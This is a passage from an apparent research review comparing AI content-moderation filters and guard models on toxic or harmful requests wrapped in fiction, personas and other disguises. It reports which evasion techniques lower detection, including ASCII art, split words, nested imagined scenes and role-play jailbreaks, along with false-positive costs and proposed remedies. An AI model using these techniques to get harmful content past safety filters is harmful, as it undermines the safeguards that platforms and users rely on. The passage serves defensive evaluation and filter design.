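| Drawn in ASCII art | 10.1% / 0.5% | 43.1% / 44.0% |
| Sensitive words split or altered | 91.0% / 0.5% | 38.4% / 51.0% |
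| Nonsense text added at the end | 90.8% / 0.0% | 10.3% / 4.0% |
| Last in a series of harmless questions | 91.7% / 0.5% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Among harmless questions, but not last | 89.4% / 1.0% | 6.5% / 5.0% |

Scenarios lower detection by generalists more than most other techniques do, but far less than ASCII art does. They also produce a false-positive rate of 16.8%, the second highest in the column. Generalists seem to treat the scenario itself as a sign of harm.

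The dedicated detectors flagged harmless requests in scenarios more often than harmful ones. LLM Guard flagged 63.0% of the harmless requests and 51.9% of the harmful ones, and PIGuard flagged 94.0% and 91.3%. They detect the frame and ignore the content inside it, so their detection rates are almost no evidence of whether they can recognise toxic content in a story.

The last two rows relate to the dilution effect that Ghorbanpour and Fraser found in smaller models. A few harmless questions hardly affected the median generalist, but they did affect Mistral Large 3, which detected 88.2% of harmful requests when they came at the end of the series and only 32.4% when they came earlier. Evidently, a large model can still overlook a request because of its position.

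### The same filters without the frame

A miss rate on framed requests is hard to interpret without the miss rate on plain ones. Ten systems appear in both parts of BELLS-O: nine generalists and Lakera Guard, a commercial filter that also works as a dedicated detector.

| Filter | Detection: plain | Detection: in a scenario | False positives: plain | False positives: in a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
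| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 99.2% | 20.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 95.0% | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.5% | 94.8% | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 93.9% | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 92.3% | 1.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | 85.3% | 0.9% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.9% | 71.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% | 63.1% | 0.1% | 7.0% |
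| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 10.3% |

Framing raised detection for five of the filters and lowered it for the other five. It helped harmful requests get past Mistral Large 3, for example, but not GPT-5.2. False positives rose for all ten filters, so on this evidence framing more consistently leads filters to flag harmless requests than to miss harmful ones.

The two columns need to be read together. Ministral 3B's detection rate barely changed, but the model also flagged 82% of the harmless requests, so the stable rate is weak evidence of robustness.

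The comparison isn't exact because the plain set contains 100 hate speech texts and several hundred requests from older datasets that the framed set leaves out. Hate speech was harder than average for most of these filters to detect. Without it, gpt-oss-120b's plain detection rate would be about 95%, slightly above its framed rate instead of slightly below it. GPT-5.2's would be about 92%, still below its framed rate. The framed results also come from a single run, while the plain ones are averages over five runs.

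The totals also give only a range for the evasion rate, because they don't show which requests were flagged in one form and passed in the other. With hate speech excluded, Mistral Large 3 flagged 91% of plain harmful requests and passed 36.9% of framed ones. If it would also have flagged 91% of the 620 requests behind the framed set when they were plain, then between 31% and 41% of those flagged requests must have passed once framed. The lower figure assumes that the model also missed the framed version of every request it missed when plain.

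The false-alarm rate also depends on which requests are labeled harmless. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a manipulative scenario as harmless because they judge the request's intent rather than its framing. This is a reasonable rule, but their persona scenarios set ethical constraints aside. A deployer might well want to know about a user who does this, even if the user then asks for a soup recipe. Ordinary fiction rarely instructs anyone to ignore ethics, so a filter that flags 19% of these harmless requests could flag far fewer ordinary stories.

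Newer or larger models from the same developer tended to flag fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. In the scenario slot, GPT-5.4 detected 92.4% of the harmful requests, against 95.0% for GPT-5.2, and flagged 12% of the harmless ones, against 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9.6% of the harmless requests, against 30.4% for Sonnet 4.5, and its detection rate was five points lower. In both cases false alarms fell by more than detections, so the newer model separated harmful from harmless requests better. GPT-5-mini had the widest gap between detection rate (92.4%) and false alarm rate (7.0%) of the filters in this test.

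A second test in the benchmark disguises or rephrases requests using 148 techniques, including imaginary worlds, applied singly, in pairs or in larger groups. Combining techniques did not make harmful prompts harder to detect, but it did increase false positives. The median generalist detected 85.3% of harmful prompts with one technique and 88.5% with three or more, while its false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. All of these prompts come from ten harmful requests and one harmless sentence, so the trend could differ for other requests.

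### Why the two BELLS studies disagree

BELLS-O succeeds the benchmark that Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* to compare six general-purpose models with specialised filters on the market. The general-purpose models clearly outperformed the filters. GPT-4 had the highest combined score, 0.926, while the best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. NeMo itself runs on GPT-3.5, so its result is only partly that of a specialised system. The paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson" in AI research that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat hand-built ones.

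In the later benchmark, the best guard models and the best generalists tie on plain requests. Some guard models may have caught up within a year, but much of the change comes from which specialised systems the studies included. Two of the five in the 2025 ranking, LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, are built to recognise jailbreak attempts, and Mariaccia and colleagues also tested them on direct questions, which contain no jailbreak to detect. LLM Guard detected none of the direct requests in nine of 11 harm categories.

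Two column headings in the study's main table appear to be swapped. The table lists LLM Guard's detection rate as 79.9% and its "adversarial" detection rate as 0.2%, but the results by category show that the 0.2% figure is for direct requests. If the headings are exchanged, LLM Guard caught 79.9% of disguised requests, more than Mistral Large (64.4%) or DeepSeek V3 (60.5%) but less than GPT-4 (86.8%). On that reading, the general-purpose models' advantage over LLM Guard was much larger on direct requests than on disguised ones.

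Llama Guard 4, the only guard model in the category results, detected about 63% of direct requests on average. It also did poorly in the later benchmark, scoring 70.4%. The 2025 study didn't include the guard models that tie with generalists in that benchmark, such as Qwen3Guard.

The later study agrees better with the earlier one on disguised requests. Generalists had a higher median detection rate than dedicated detectors on three of the four jailbreak datasets, and their median false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the detectors. On the fourth dataset, a public collection of jailbreak prompts from real users, the detectors' median detection rate was 91.8% and the generalists' was about 73%. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of that collection but only 68.9% of the newly generated scenarios. Training on well-known prompts would explain the pattern, though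 nobody has shown that these detectors were trained on them.

The 2025 study sorts disguises into syntactic (such as encoded text), narrative and generative ones. Narrative disguises are ready-made templates, some with nested stories. Generative ones come from a language model that keeps revising a request until it works, for instance by presenting it as help with a novel. Generalist filters did well against narrative disguises and worse against generative ones. Both kinds can contain fiction, so this hints that a story tailored to a particular request passes more often than a stock story. But the revisions could also have changed the request itself, which would explain some of the difference.

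In the same study, Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A chatbot's compliance rate therefore can't be used as a filter's miss rate, because it would have made both models look like much worse filters than they were.

### Guard models on public and new prompts

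The framed part of BELLS-O does not include guard models, but Young tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public datasets, including 500 ordinary conversations, and the other 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

These figures are accuracies, so they also count harmless prompts that the model correctly passed. That complicates the comparison, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A model that passed every prompt would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% on the new set.

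Detection rates can be estimated from the study's totals. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. Up to ten of those could be harmless, so it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 harmful prompts, or 29–36%. The same calculation gives a detection rate of 90–91% for the public set.

| Guard model | Accuracy: public / new | Estimated detection: public | Estimated detection: new |
|---|---|---|---|
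| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The collapse of the three best models is real, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which the paper singles out for generalising best, also stayed level, but it caught only about half of the well-known attacks to begin with, so it had less room to get worse on new ones.

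Young suggests that the better models may have seen the public prompts in training (contamination), but acknowledges that this is unproven. The prompts had been available long enough for this to happen. If contamination were the only explanation, however, Qwen3Guard would do badly on any unfamiliar prompt, and it doesn't. At least 660 of the 1,100 plain harmful texts in BELLS-O were written or generated for that benchmark. Qwen3Guard missed only about 56 of the 1,100, so it detected more than 91% of the new texts even if all the misses were among them.

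A better explanation is that Young's new prompts differ in style from the public ones, which tend to ask for something harmful outright. Over half of the new prompts present the request as academic research or corporate security work, and many avoid harmful words. Qwen3Guard may have learned to recognise blunt requests without memorising specific ones. Someone could test this by putting the public requests into professional frames and writing new requests in the public ones' blunt style. If the framed public requests passed the filter and the new blunt ones didn't, contamination would explain little of the difference in results.

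Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one group of ten "boundary cases", nearly every pass is counted as a miss, yet one of the examples is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. A filter should pass that question, and the answer might prevent an accident. One of the business prompts is about how a company detects gradual damage to its machinery. The annotators agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same standard. Some of the "successful" prompts may be harmless, as in the invented case of the 1,000 stories.

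The study is large but offers limited evidence on persona and fiction. Its published examples with a novelist and a video-game character come from a group of only ten prompts, not all of which are necessarily fiction. The guard models passed 81.1% of these on average. They missed 45.9% of the larger collection of real jailbreak prompts. Role-play prompts, alongside requests framed as research, made up much of what most of the models got wrong. The data contains no plain versions of those prompts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 45.9% is due to the role-play.

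Two of the guard models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Given a role-play prompt to treat a customer as a VIP, Nemotron followed the persona frame as an instruction and began playing the customer-service agent. This may depend on how the model is set up, since Waibl and colleagues used the same Nemotron model in its native format and got a verdict on all 1,400 of their plain texts.

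### Filters before and after a chatbot

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters on chatbot prompts and, where the filter allowed it, on the replies. They merged five benchmarks into a set of 417 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and used ten attack techniques against seven chatbots. A prompt passed only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

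One of the techniques, DeepInception, hides a request inside several layers of imagined scenes. This is an extreme fictional frame, but the six filters also judged the set's plain requests, which gives a baseline that the other studies lack. The table's figures for framed requests are for the prompts sent to GPT-4o.

| Filter | Flags plain harmful requests | Flags plain harmless requests | Flags harmful requests in nested scenes |
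|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 73% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 88% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 54% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 15% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 99% |

Llama Guard's evasion rate must be between about 8% and 13%, by the same reasoning as for Mistral Large 3. For OpenAI's service, the range is 5% to 35%. Both are well below what the reputation of such attacks suggests. GradSafe is the exception, with an evasion rate of at least 84%. It examines how a language model's parameters would have to change for the model to comply with a prompt, and Xin and colleagues say it fails because it depends on replies that begin in one particular way. Its high evasion rate therefore reflects a weakness in this method more than an inability to classify content.

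GPT-4, used as a judge, rated only 5% of GPT-4o's replies to the nested scenes as harmful, and none of Qwen2.5-7B's. For Qwen2.5-7B, 27% of the prompts and replies passed OpenAI's service. A filter on the replies was right to pass those replies, so the 27% shouldn't all be counted as dangerous. Operators need to know the share of attempts that are both harmful and unflagged, which can't exceed the lower of the harmful rate and the unflagged rate.

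The study's main conclusion is that nearly every technique can be detected by at least one filter. This is weaker than it sounds, partly because Prompt Guard, which catches almost everything, also flagged every harmless request in the baseline test, so its detections don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless text. The conclusion would also hold if each filter caught a different technique and missed the others, which wouldn't help an operator who has to choose one filter before knowing which techniques will be used.

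The operator could run all six filters and block any request that at least one of them flags, but with Prompt Guard included, that would block every request. The other five would together flag at least 14% of plain harmless requests, because o3 alone flags that many, and could flag as many as 43% if no two of them flagged the same one.

The more impressive result came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that usually let through less than 5% of prompts, whatever the technique. The claim therefore holds for this one filter against nearly all the techniques. But Xin and colleagues measured its 14% false-positive rate on plain harmless requests, without putting them into the same disguises. GPT-5.2's rise from 0.3% to 19% in BELLS-O suggests that doing so could make a large difference.

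Some entries in the study's tables also contradict one another. For one technique against GPT-4-Turbo, the tables report that Llama Guard flags 92% of the prompts and that 21% pass both stages, but if 92% are flagged, at most 8% could pass both. The row for nested scenes sent to GPT-4o has no such contradiction, but small differences elsewhere in the tables deserve little weight.

### From requests to insults

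All these framed rates come mainly from requests, while Gorse's remark is a statement. The only large set of statements in these studies is the plain hate speech in BELLS-O, 100 texts that mostly assert something about a protected group. The 24 filters tested on them detected 73.3% on average, compared with about 90% for requests involving physical harm. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 85.0%, GPT-5.2 64.4% and Llama Guard 4 42.2%.

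Frames work best on texts that a filter is already unsure about, so they might get a larger share of insults than of requests past it. The generalists' short prompt could contribute to this, since it uses the word "prompt" for the text to be judged, and a remark about a group isn't a request. But a frame can make an insult less harmful, which it can't do for dangerous instructions, so a higher pass rate for insults would be partly correct.

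The table lists the share of harmful texts that passed, with the closest available baseline. The BELLS-O row for generalists uses the median of the nine with results on both tests.

| Study | Text | Frame | Filter | Passed without frame | Passed with frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | Requests | Persona, hypothetical and three other scenarios, pooled | Nine generalists | 10.5% | 14.7% |
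| Waibl and colleagues | Requests | The same | Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 0.8%, with 94% false positives |
| Waibl and colleagues | Hateful statements | None | 24 filters, average | 26.7% | Not tested |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | Requests | Narrative, generative and syntactic disguises, pooled | GPT-4 | 13.4% | 13.2% |
| Young | Requests | Mostly research and business | Qwen3Guard-8B | 9–10%, on different prompts, some with role-play | 64–71% |
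| Young | Real jailbreak prompts | Often role-play | Guard models, pooled | No plain version | 45.9% |
| Xin and colleagues | Requests | Nested imagined scenes | Llama Guard, prompts only | 4% | 12% |
| Xin and colleagues | Requests | Nested imagined scenes | o3, prompts only | 1% | 1% |

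## Catching framed toxicity without blocking fiction, quotation and debate

A filter that flagged every text containing an insult would have an evasion rate of zero, but it would also flag Gorse's scene in a novel, a news report about a quarrel in Pellwick, and the neighbour's comment that calling people from Pellwick too dim to boil an egg is a tired joke. Filters already make this kind of error. In BELLS-O, all ten filters produced more false positives when harmless requests were placed inside scenarios.

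### Censoring the people who object

Counterspeech answers hateful or false claims and often has to repeat them. In their 2024 study, Gligorić and colleagues took harmful statements from existing datasets, each paired with a reply disputing it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while some of the replies to misinformation came from social media.

GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 classified each text as using or mentioning the harmful language. In a separate, ordinary moderation task, they labelled texts as hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as use. In moderation, it flagged only 8.9% of those replies, but it also missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective's toxicity score did worse, flagging 20% of the replies and missing 37% of the hateful statements.

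GPT-4's errors on the two tasks tended to coincide. Across hate speech and misinformation, it flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of the others. This doesn't prove the first error caused the second, because some replies may be hard to classify on both tasks. Changing the prompt gives better evidence about the cause.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies to hate speech flagged | Hateful statements caught |
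|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With a rule that mentioning hateful language isn't hate speech | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With worked examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With the rule, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full prompt removed more than four fifths of the false alarms but lowered the detection rate by 2.4 percentage points. On misinformation, false alarms fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, and detection again dropped by 2.4 points. The deployer also pays for a longer prompt and for the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

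Some false alarms seemed to depend on surface features. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies concerning Jewish people but less than 1% of those concerning migrants. It also wrongly flagged replies with quotation marks more often than replies without them, even though quotation marks are the clearest sign of a mention. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use them to distance themselves from more severe language. The comparison is weak for hate speech, however, because GPT-4 wrongly flagged only two of seven replies with quotation marks and six of 83 without.

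These results are dated and don't seem to have been independently replicated on current models. The closest test is in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built 163 pairs of sentences that share a subject but differ in framing. In 72 pairs, both sentences contain the same slur against a woman, but one condemns it.

Yadav and Bhardwaj count a pair as correct only if the model labels both sentences correctly. This measure is useful for frames because a filter that flags everything gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. On the 72 slur pairs, the best simple classifier was 93% accurate on single sentences but got only 82% of the pairs right. A leading LLM made no errors on the whole benchmark, but it had helped create the benchmark, so they treat its score as an optimistic ceiling. They supply software for testing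 other LLMs but haven't run it.

Some of the labels are debatable too. The paper's main example of "use" translates as a report that someone called a woman a slur, so the slur is arguably mentioned rather than used.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

Filters also differ in how much the words around an offensive word affect their scores. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million templated sentences about 125 groups. Most were hateful, but 318,750 were positive. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02 out of 1, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1.

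The systems' scores differed much more on sentences that praised a group but called it by a slur. For sentences with slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's moderation service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude seems to have treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while OpenAI's service seems to have given more weight to the friendly sentence.

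It isn't obvious which was right. Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate speech, and a reader from the group might well agree. A system that reacts strongly to the slur will probably also flag a bigot's dialogue in a novel and a complaint about the slur. A system that weighs the whole sentence can allow both, but it may also miss real abuse that is framed as friendly or fictional.

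The same score can also lead to different decisions in different systems. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's service flags texts above 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that scores 0.5. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the effective threshold varied with the group mentioned and was close to zero for some slurs. The study used short template sentences without a speaker or setting, so it shows how the systems treat words that might appear inside a frame but doesn't test the effect of the frame itself.

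### Misses and false alarms in commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. It shows how much the balance between misses and false positives can shift with the material. The table gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate, on three datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

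| Service | Civil Comments (longer, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 32.0% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 22.4% / 50.3% |

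OpenAI's service flagged too much on HateXplain and missed too much on SBIC. An operator who tested it only on short, explicit posts would conclude that it was too strict and might loosen it, which would let through more politely worded abuse. Google's low miss rates mean little because it also raised so many false alarms. In a fourth dataset, ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

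The audit also found that the services flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs. Some of the errors probably come from badly set thresholds. On ToxiGen, which consists mostly of machine-written implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts but flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its scores separated the two kinds fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Lowering the threshold is the easiest fix available, but it doesn't stop milder insults from passing when they are framed.

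### Whether a model follows the rule it receives

A deployer could instead write a more precise policy. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models apply the rule in the prompt or fall back on a general sense of what is unsafe. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B the same texts under three separate rules:

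- The *appearance* rule prohibits offensive language on the surface, but exempts mild, joking or quoted words unless they are severe, repeated or dominant.
- The *intention* rule prohibits texts whose author promotes harm, but exempts quotation, criticism and reporting.
- The *demonstration* rule prohibits usable instructions for causing harm.

Existing datasets have no labels for these rules, so GPT-4.1 scored every text on six features, such as offensive wording and neutrality of stance. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. Five people also labelled a sample of 200 texts. They agreed with one another 70% of the time on appearance, 71% on intention and 83% on demonstration. Their majority labels matched the formulas' labels 82%, 84% and 98% of the time, respectively.

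Under the appearance rule, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations in Civil Comments but was only 63% accurate, because it flagged many acceptable comments. Zhang and colleagues report that the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the rule exempts. People matched the labels 82% of the time, so labeling errors probably don't explain all of these mistakes. Under the intention rule, GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of the violations in the same dataset.

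The most revealing test uses texts that violate one rule but not the other. For example, a question about how to get away with murder may violate the intention rule but contains no instructions. The four models got both verdicts right on 6% to 17% of such texts in ToxicChat. Flagging a random half of the texts under each rule would get both right on 25%. The models did worse than chance because they often gave the same verdict under both rules.

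They distinguished appearance from intention better, and that distinction matters more for quotation and fiction. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right on 74% of the Civil Comments texts where these two rules conflict. But a model could do well on those texts just by being strict under one rule and lenient under the other. GPT-5.2 seems to have partly done this, since it got both verdicts right on only 46% of the texts where the rules agree.

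### "Ignore the frame" and "allow fiction"

A forum could instruct its filter either to ignore the frame or to allow fiction. Gorse's scene should be blocked under the first policy and allowed under the second. Zhang and colleagues tested neither policy, but their results give reason to doubt that either instruction would work reliably on its own. The appearance rule's exemption for quoted words didn't stop the models from flagging them. An exemption for fiction could fail in the same way, or it could make the filter more lenient towards everything, as the exception for reclaimed slurs did in Chance and Chang's test of ShieldGemma.

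The forum can check whether the filter applies the exemption correctly by running the same texts under both policies. The scene's verdict should change, but the plain insult should fail both times, and a soup recipe should pass both times. If only the scene's verdict changes, the filter is probably applying the exemption as intended. If the plain insult also starts to pass, the policy has merely lowered the filter's scores in general.

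One policy can tell a judge both to ignore framing and to allow fiction, but it needs careful wording. *REINS* (2026) instructs models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful to ignore the framing of the user's prompt, and to pass a purely fictional reply unless it contains usable harmful details. These rules are compatible because the frame to ignore is in the request and the fiction to allow is in the reply. Even so, the judges reached different verdicts on a reply describing an invented alien species. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed it because the reply didn't refer to real human groups.

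Current models can also apply an ordinary policy in opposite ways. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 evaluated a comment that said "Kill it with fire!" about a government. Gemma classified it as political hyperbole and allowed it under the policy's exception for harsh criticism, while Qwen classified it as incitement to violence.

### The cost of catching 200 more

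Even when the policy is well understood, the operator still has to decide how strict the filter should be. In a made-up example, a site receives 100,000 roleplay messages, of which 1% are toxic. A stricter setting raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 6%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages caught (of 1,000) | 600 | 800 | +200 |
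| Acceptable messages flagged (of 99,000) | 1,980 | 5,940 | +3,960 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 23% | 12% | −11 points |

Detection improves by 20 percentage points and false positives by only four, which sounds like a good trade. But acceptable messages outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are toxic, $\Delta F$ the rise in the false-positive rate and $\Delta D$ the rise in the detection rate, the number of extra false alarms for each extra catch is

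$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta D} = \frac{0.99}{0.01} \times \frac{0.04}{0.20} = 19.8$$

The stricter setting is justified only if missing a toxic message is at least 20 times as bad as flagging an acceptable one. That might be true of a credible threat, but probably not of a remark about eggs. If 10% of the messages were toxic, the same change would produce only 1.8 false alarms for each additional toxic message caught. A setting that suits a forum after a raid by trolls can therefore be a poor choice for a roleplay site when few messages are toxic.

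Fiction is common enough for this to matter. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used an LLM to classify about 573,000 English chatbot conversations, and the LLM labelled 34% as requests for fiction. The definition covered anything "not grounded in real-world facts", so the share involving characters like Gorse must be smaller.

### Separate questions about the words and the frame

A filter that separates toxic from acceptable texts more accurately would serve the operator better than one that simply flags more. One approach is to ask separate questions about the embedded content and the frame, then combine the answers. *xList-Hate* does this for hate speech with ten yes-or-no questions. Most concern the content, such as whether the text targets a protected group, insults it or calls for its exclusion. The ninth is whether the speaker endorses the hateful message or is quoting, criticising or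 satirising it, and the tenth is whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked.

The model answers each question in a separate call that doesn't include its other answers, so its answer about a slur can't directly influence its answer about endorsement. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled data, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. For a version of Gorse's scene about a protected group, the answers might include "insulting" and "not endorsed", a combination the tree could learn to pass.

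The checklist outperformed a direct yes-or-no question in most tests. The table shows the AUROC of three models on HateXplain and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that includes counterspeech.

| Model | HateCheck: direct / checklist | HateXplain: direct / checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.81 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.80 |

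With the checklist, the small Gemma model did better on all five datasets in the study than the large one did when giving direct verdicts. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did slightly worse with the checklist on two of the five.

The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its prompts included explanations and examples and its decision tree learned from labelled data. The direct prompt had neither advantage, so some of the gain may not come from separating the frame from the words. When the checklist and the fine-tuned models both learned from the largest dataset, the fine-tuned models had higher average AUROCs on the other four datasets.

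On one workstation graphics card, Gemma 3 27B needed 2.7 seconds per text for the ten calls, so the 100,000 roleplay messages would take about 75 hours. The 4B model needed 0.19 seconds per text, or about five hours for all the messages.

A site could save most of that time by running the checklist only on messages that a faster filter has flagged. The stricter setting flags 6,740 messages, which the large model could process in about five hours. If the checklist confirmed 90% of the toxic ones and cleared 80% of the false alarms, the site would catch 720 toxic messages and wrongly flag 1,188 acceptable ones, which is better than the looser setting on both counts. These rates are invented and may be optimistic, since the large model could easily misjudge the same scenes as the first filter.

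The rule that combines the answers can also let framed toxicity through again. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image filtering, gives an example policy for gaming platforms that allows fictional violence and blocks real violence unless it appears with fictional material, as when a game screenshot is laid over real footage. The equivalent rule for text would allow the three-sentence "short story" on Pellwick's community page.

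### Unstated conclusions and earlier messages

Soft hate speech often leaves its conclusion unstated. A filter could ask a model to write out what the text implies, then judge that sentence as well as the original text. From the two statements about hygiene tests, the model might produce "Keep people from Pellwick out of the village-hall kitchen", which a content rule can classify as exclusion.

The evidence is that detection rose sharply when Su and colleagues supplied the missing premise, but their experiment included no harmless texts. A model looking for hostile conclusions may find them in harmless texts too. It could derive the same sentence from the county inspector's report, although the inspector wants the cooks to wash their hands. The operator would need at least one more model call per text and would have to accept an unknown number of such false alarms. Also asking the model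 for the most innocent plausible conclusion might reduce them, but that would need testing on honest criticism of groups.

In roleplay, the missing piece is usually earlier in the conversation. Some filters, such as Qwen3Guard, seem able to use the full history well, but the cost rises quickly with length. In a conversation of 60 messages with 50 tokens each, a filter that reads every message once reads 3,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole conversation after each new message, it reads

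$$50 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 60) = 91{,}500$$

tokens, about 30 times as many. Software that stores the model's earlier computations can avoid much of the repeated work. The site would still have to keep private conversations available to the filter, and long texts can dilute a brief insult. A short running record of who plays which role, and whether anyone has asked to stop, could solve part of both problems if the model that keeps it makes few mistakes.

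### Framed examples with harmless partners

Training can address the problem directly if the examples don't teach the filter a shortcut. If a developer adds 5,000 toxic stories to the training data and no harmless ones, the filter most easily learns to label stories as toxic. Each toxic story therefore needs a harmless partner with the same frame, and each acceptable depiction of an insult needs a toxic partner with the same insult, such as the post on the Pellwick page. Then the filter can't predict the label from the frame or the insult alone.

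Yadav and Bhardwaj applied this principle to slurs. In their benchmark, exactly half of the sentences containing a slur are misogynistic. They also examined an older Hinglish dataset that lacked this balance. Its offensive expressions had been replaced with placeholders, and a rule that flagged any comment with a placeholder was 100% accurate. With the placeholders removed, simple classifiers still scored almost perfectly, because the misogynistic comments were about women while most of the harmless ones were about work and everyday matters. When Yadav and Bhardwaj tested the classifiers on sentence patterns absent from the training data, their F1 scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93.

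The same could happen with stories. If a language model writes all the toxic stories and the harmless ones come from published novels, a filter may learn to recognise the model's style.

A written policy can help developers decide which harmless partners to include. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model with an example constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. The harmless kinds include thrillers, historical battle scenes, and documenting hate for counterspeech. Gorse's scene falls somewhere between the violent fiction and the counterspeech, because it is fictional but contains contempt instead of violence, and nobody in it has to object to him.

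This remedy adds no computation when the filter runs, but writing good pairs is slow, and someone has to decide which stories are toxic. There is also little evidence that it would work for fiction. Yadav and Bhardwaj's classifiers were trained on balanced pairs and still got at least 18% of the slur pairs wrong when the wording was unfamiliar, though they were far simpler than an LLM.

### Grades and human reviewers

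Some texts will stay uncertain however the filter is trained, and a graded label can show this better than a yes or no. *RoleFUZZER* grades a villain's lines by how closely they resemble real-world hatred. The lines fully adhere to the rules if his targets stay inside the story, partially deviate if his rhetoric resembles a real form of hatred without naming a specific group, and break the rules if he attacks a real group or an obvious stand-in for one.

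The grades describe the problem better than "toxic" and "not toxic", but people can still disagree about where the boundaries are. An invented people with an invented religion might count as a vague resemblance to a real group or an obvious stand-in for one. The operator also has to decide how to handle the middle grade. Qwen3Guard put about 13% of the plain harmful requests in BELLS-O into its "controversial" category, so a site that always allowed that category would miss them. A warning, an age limit or a delay before publication might be fairer than removal, but only a human reviewer can investigate further.

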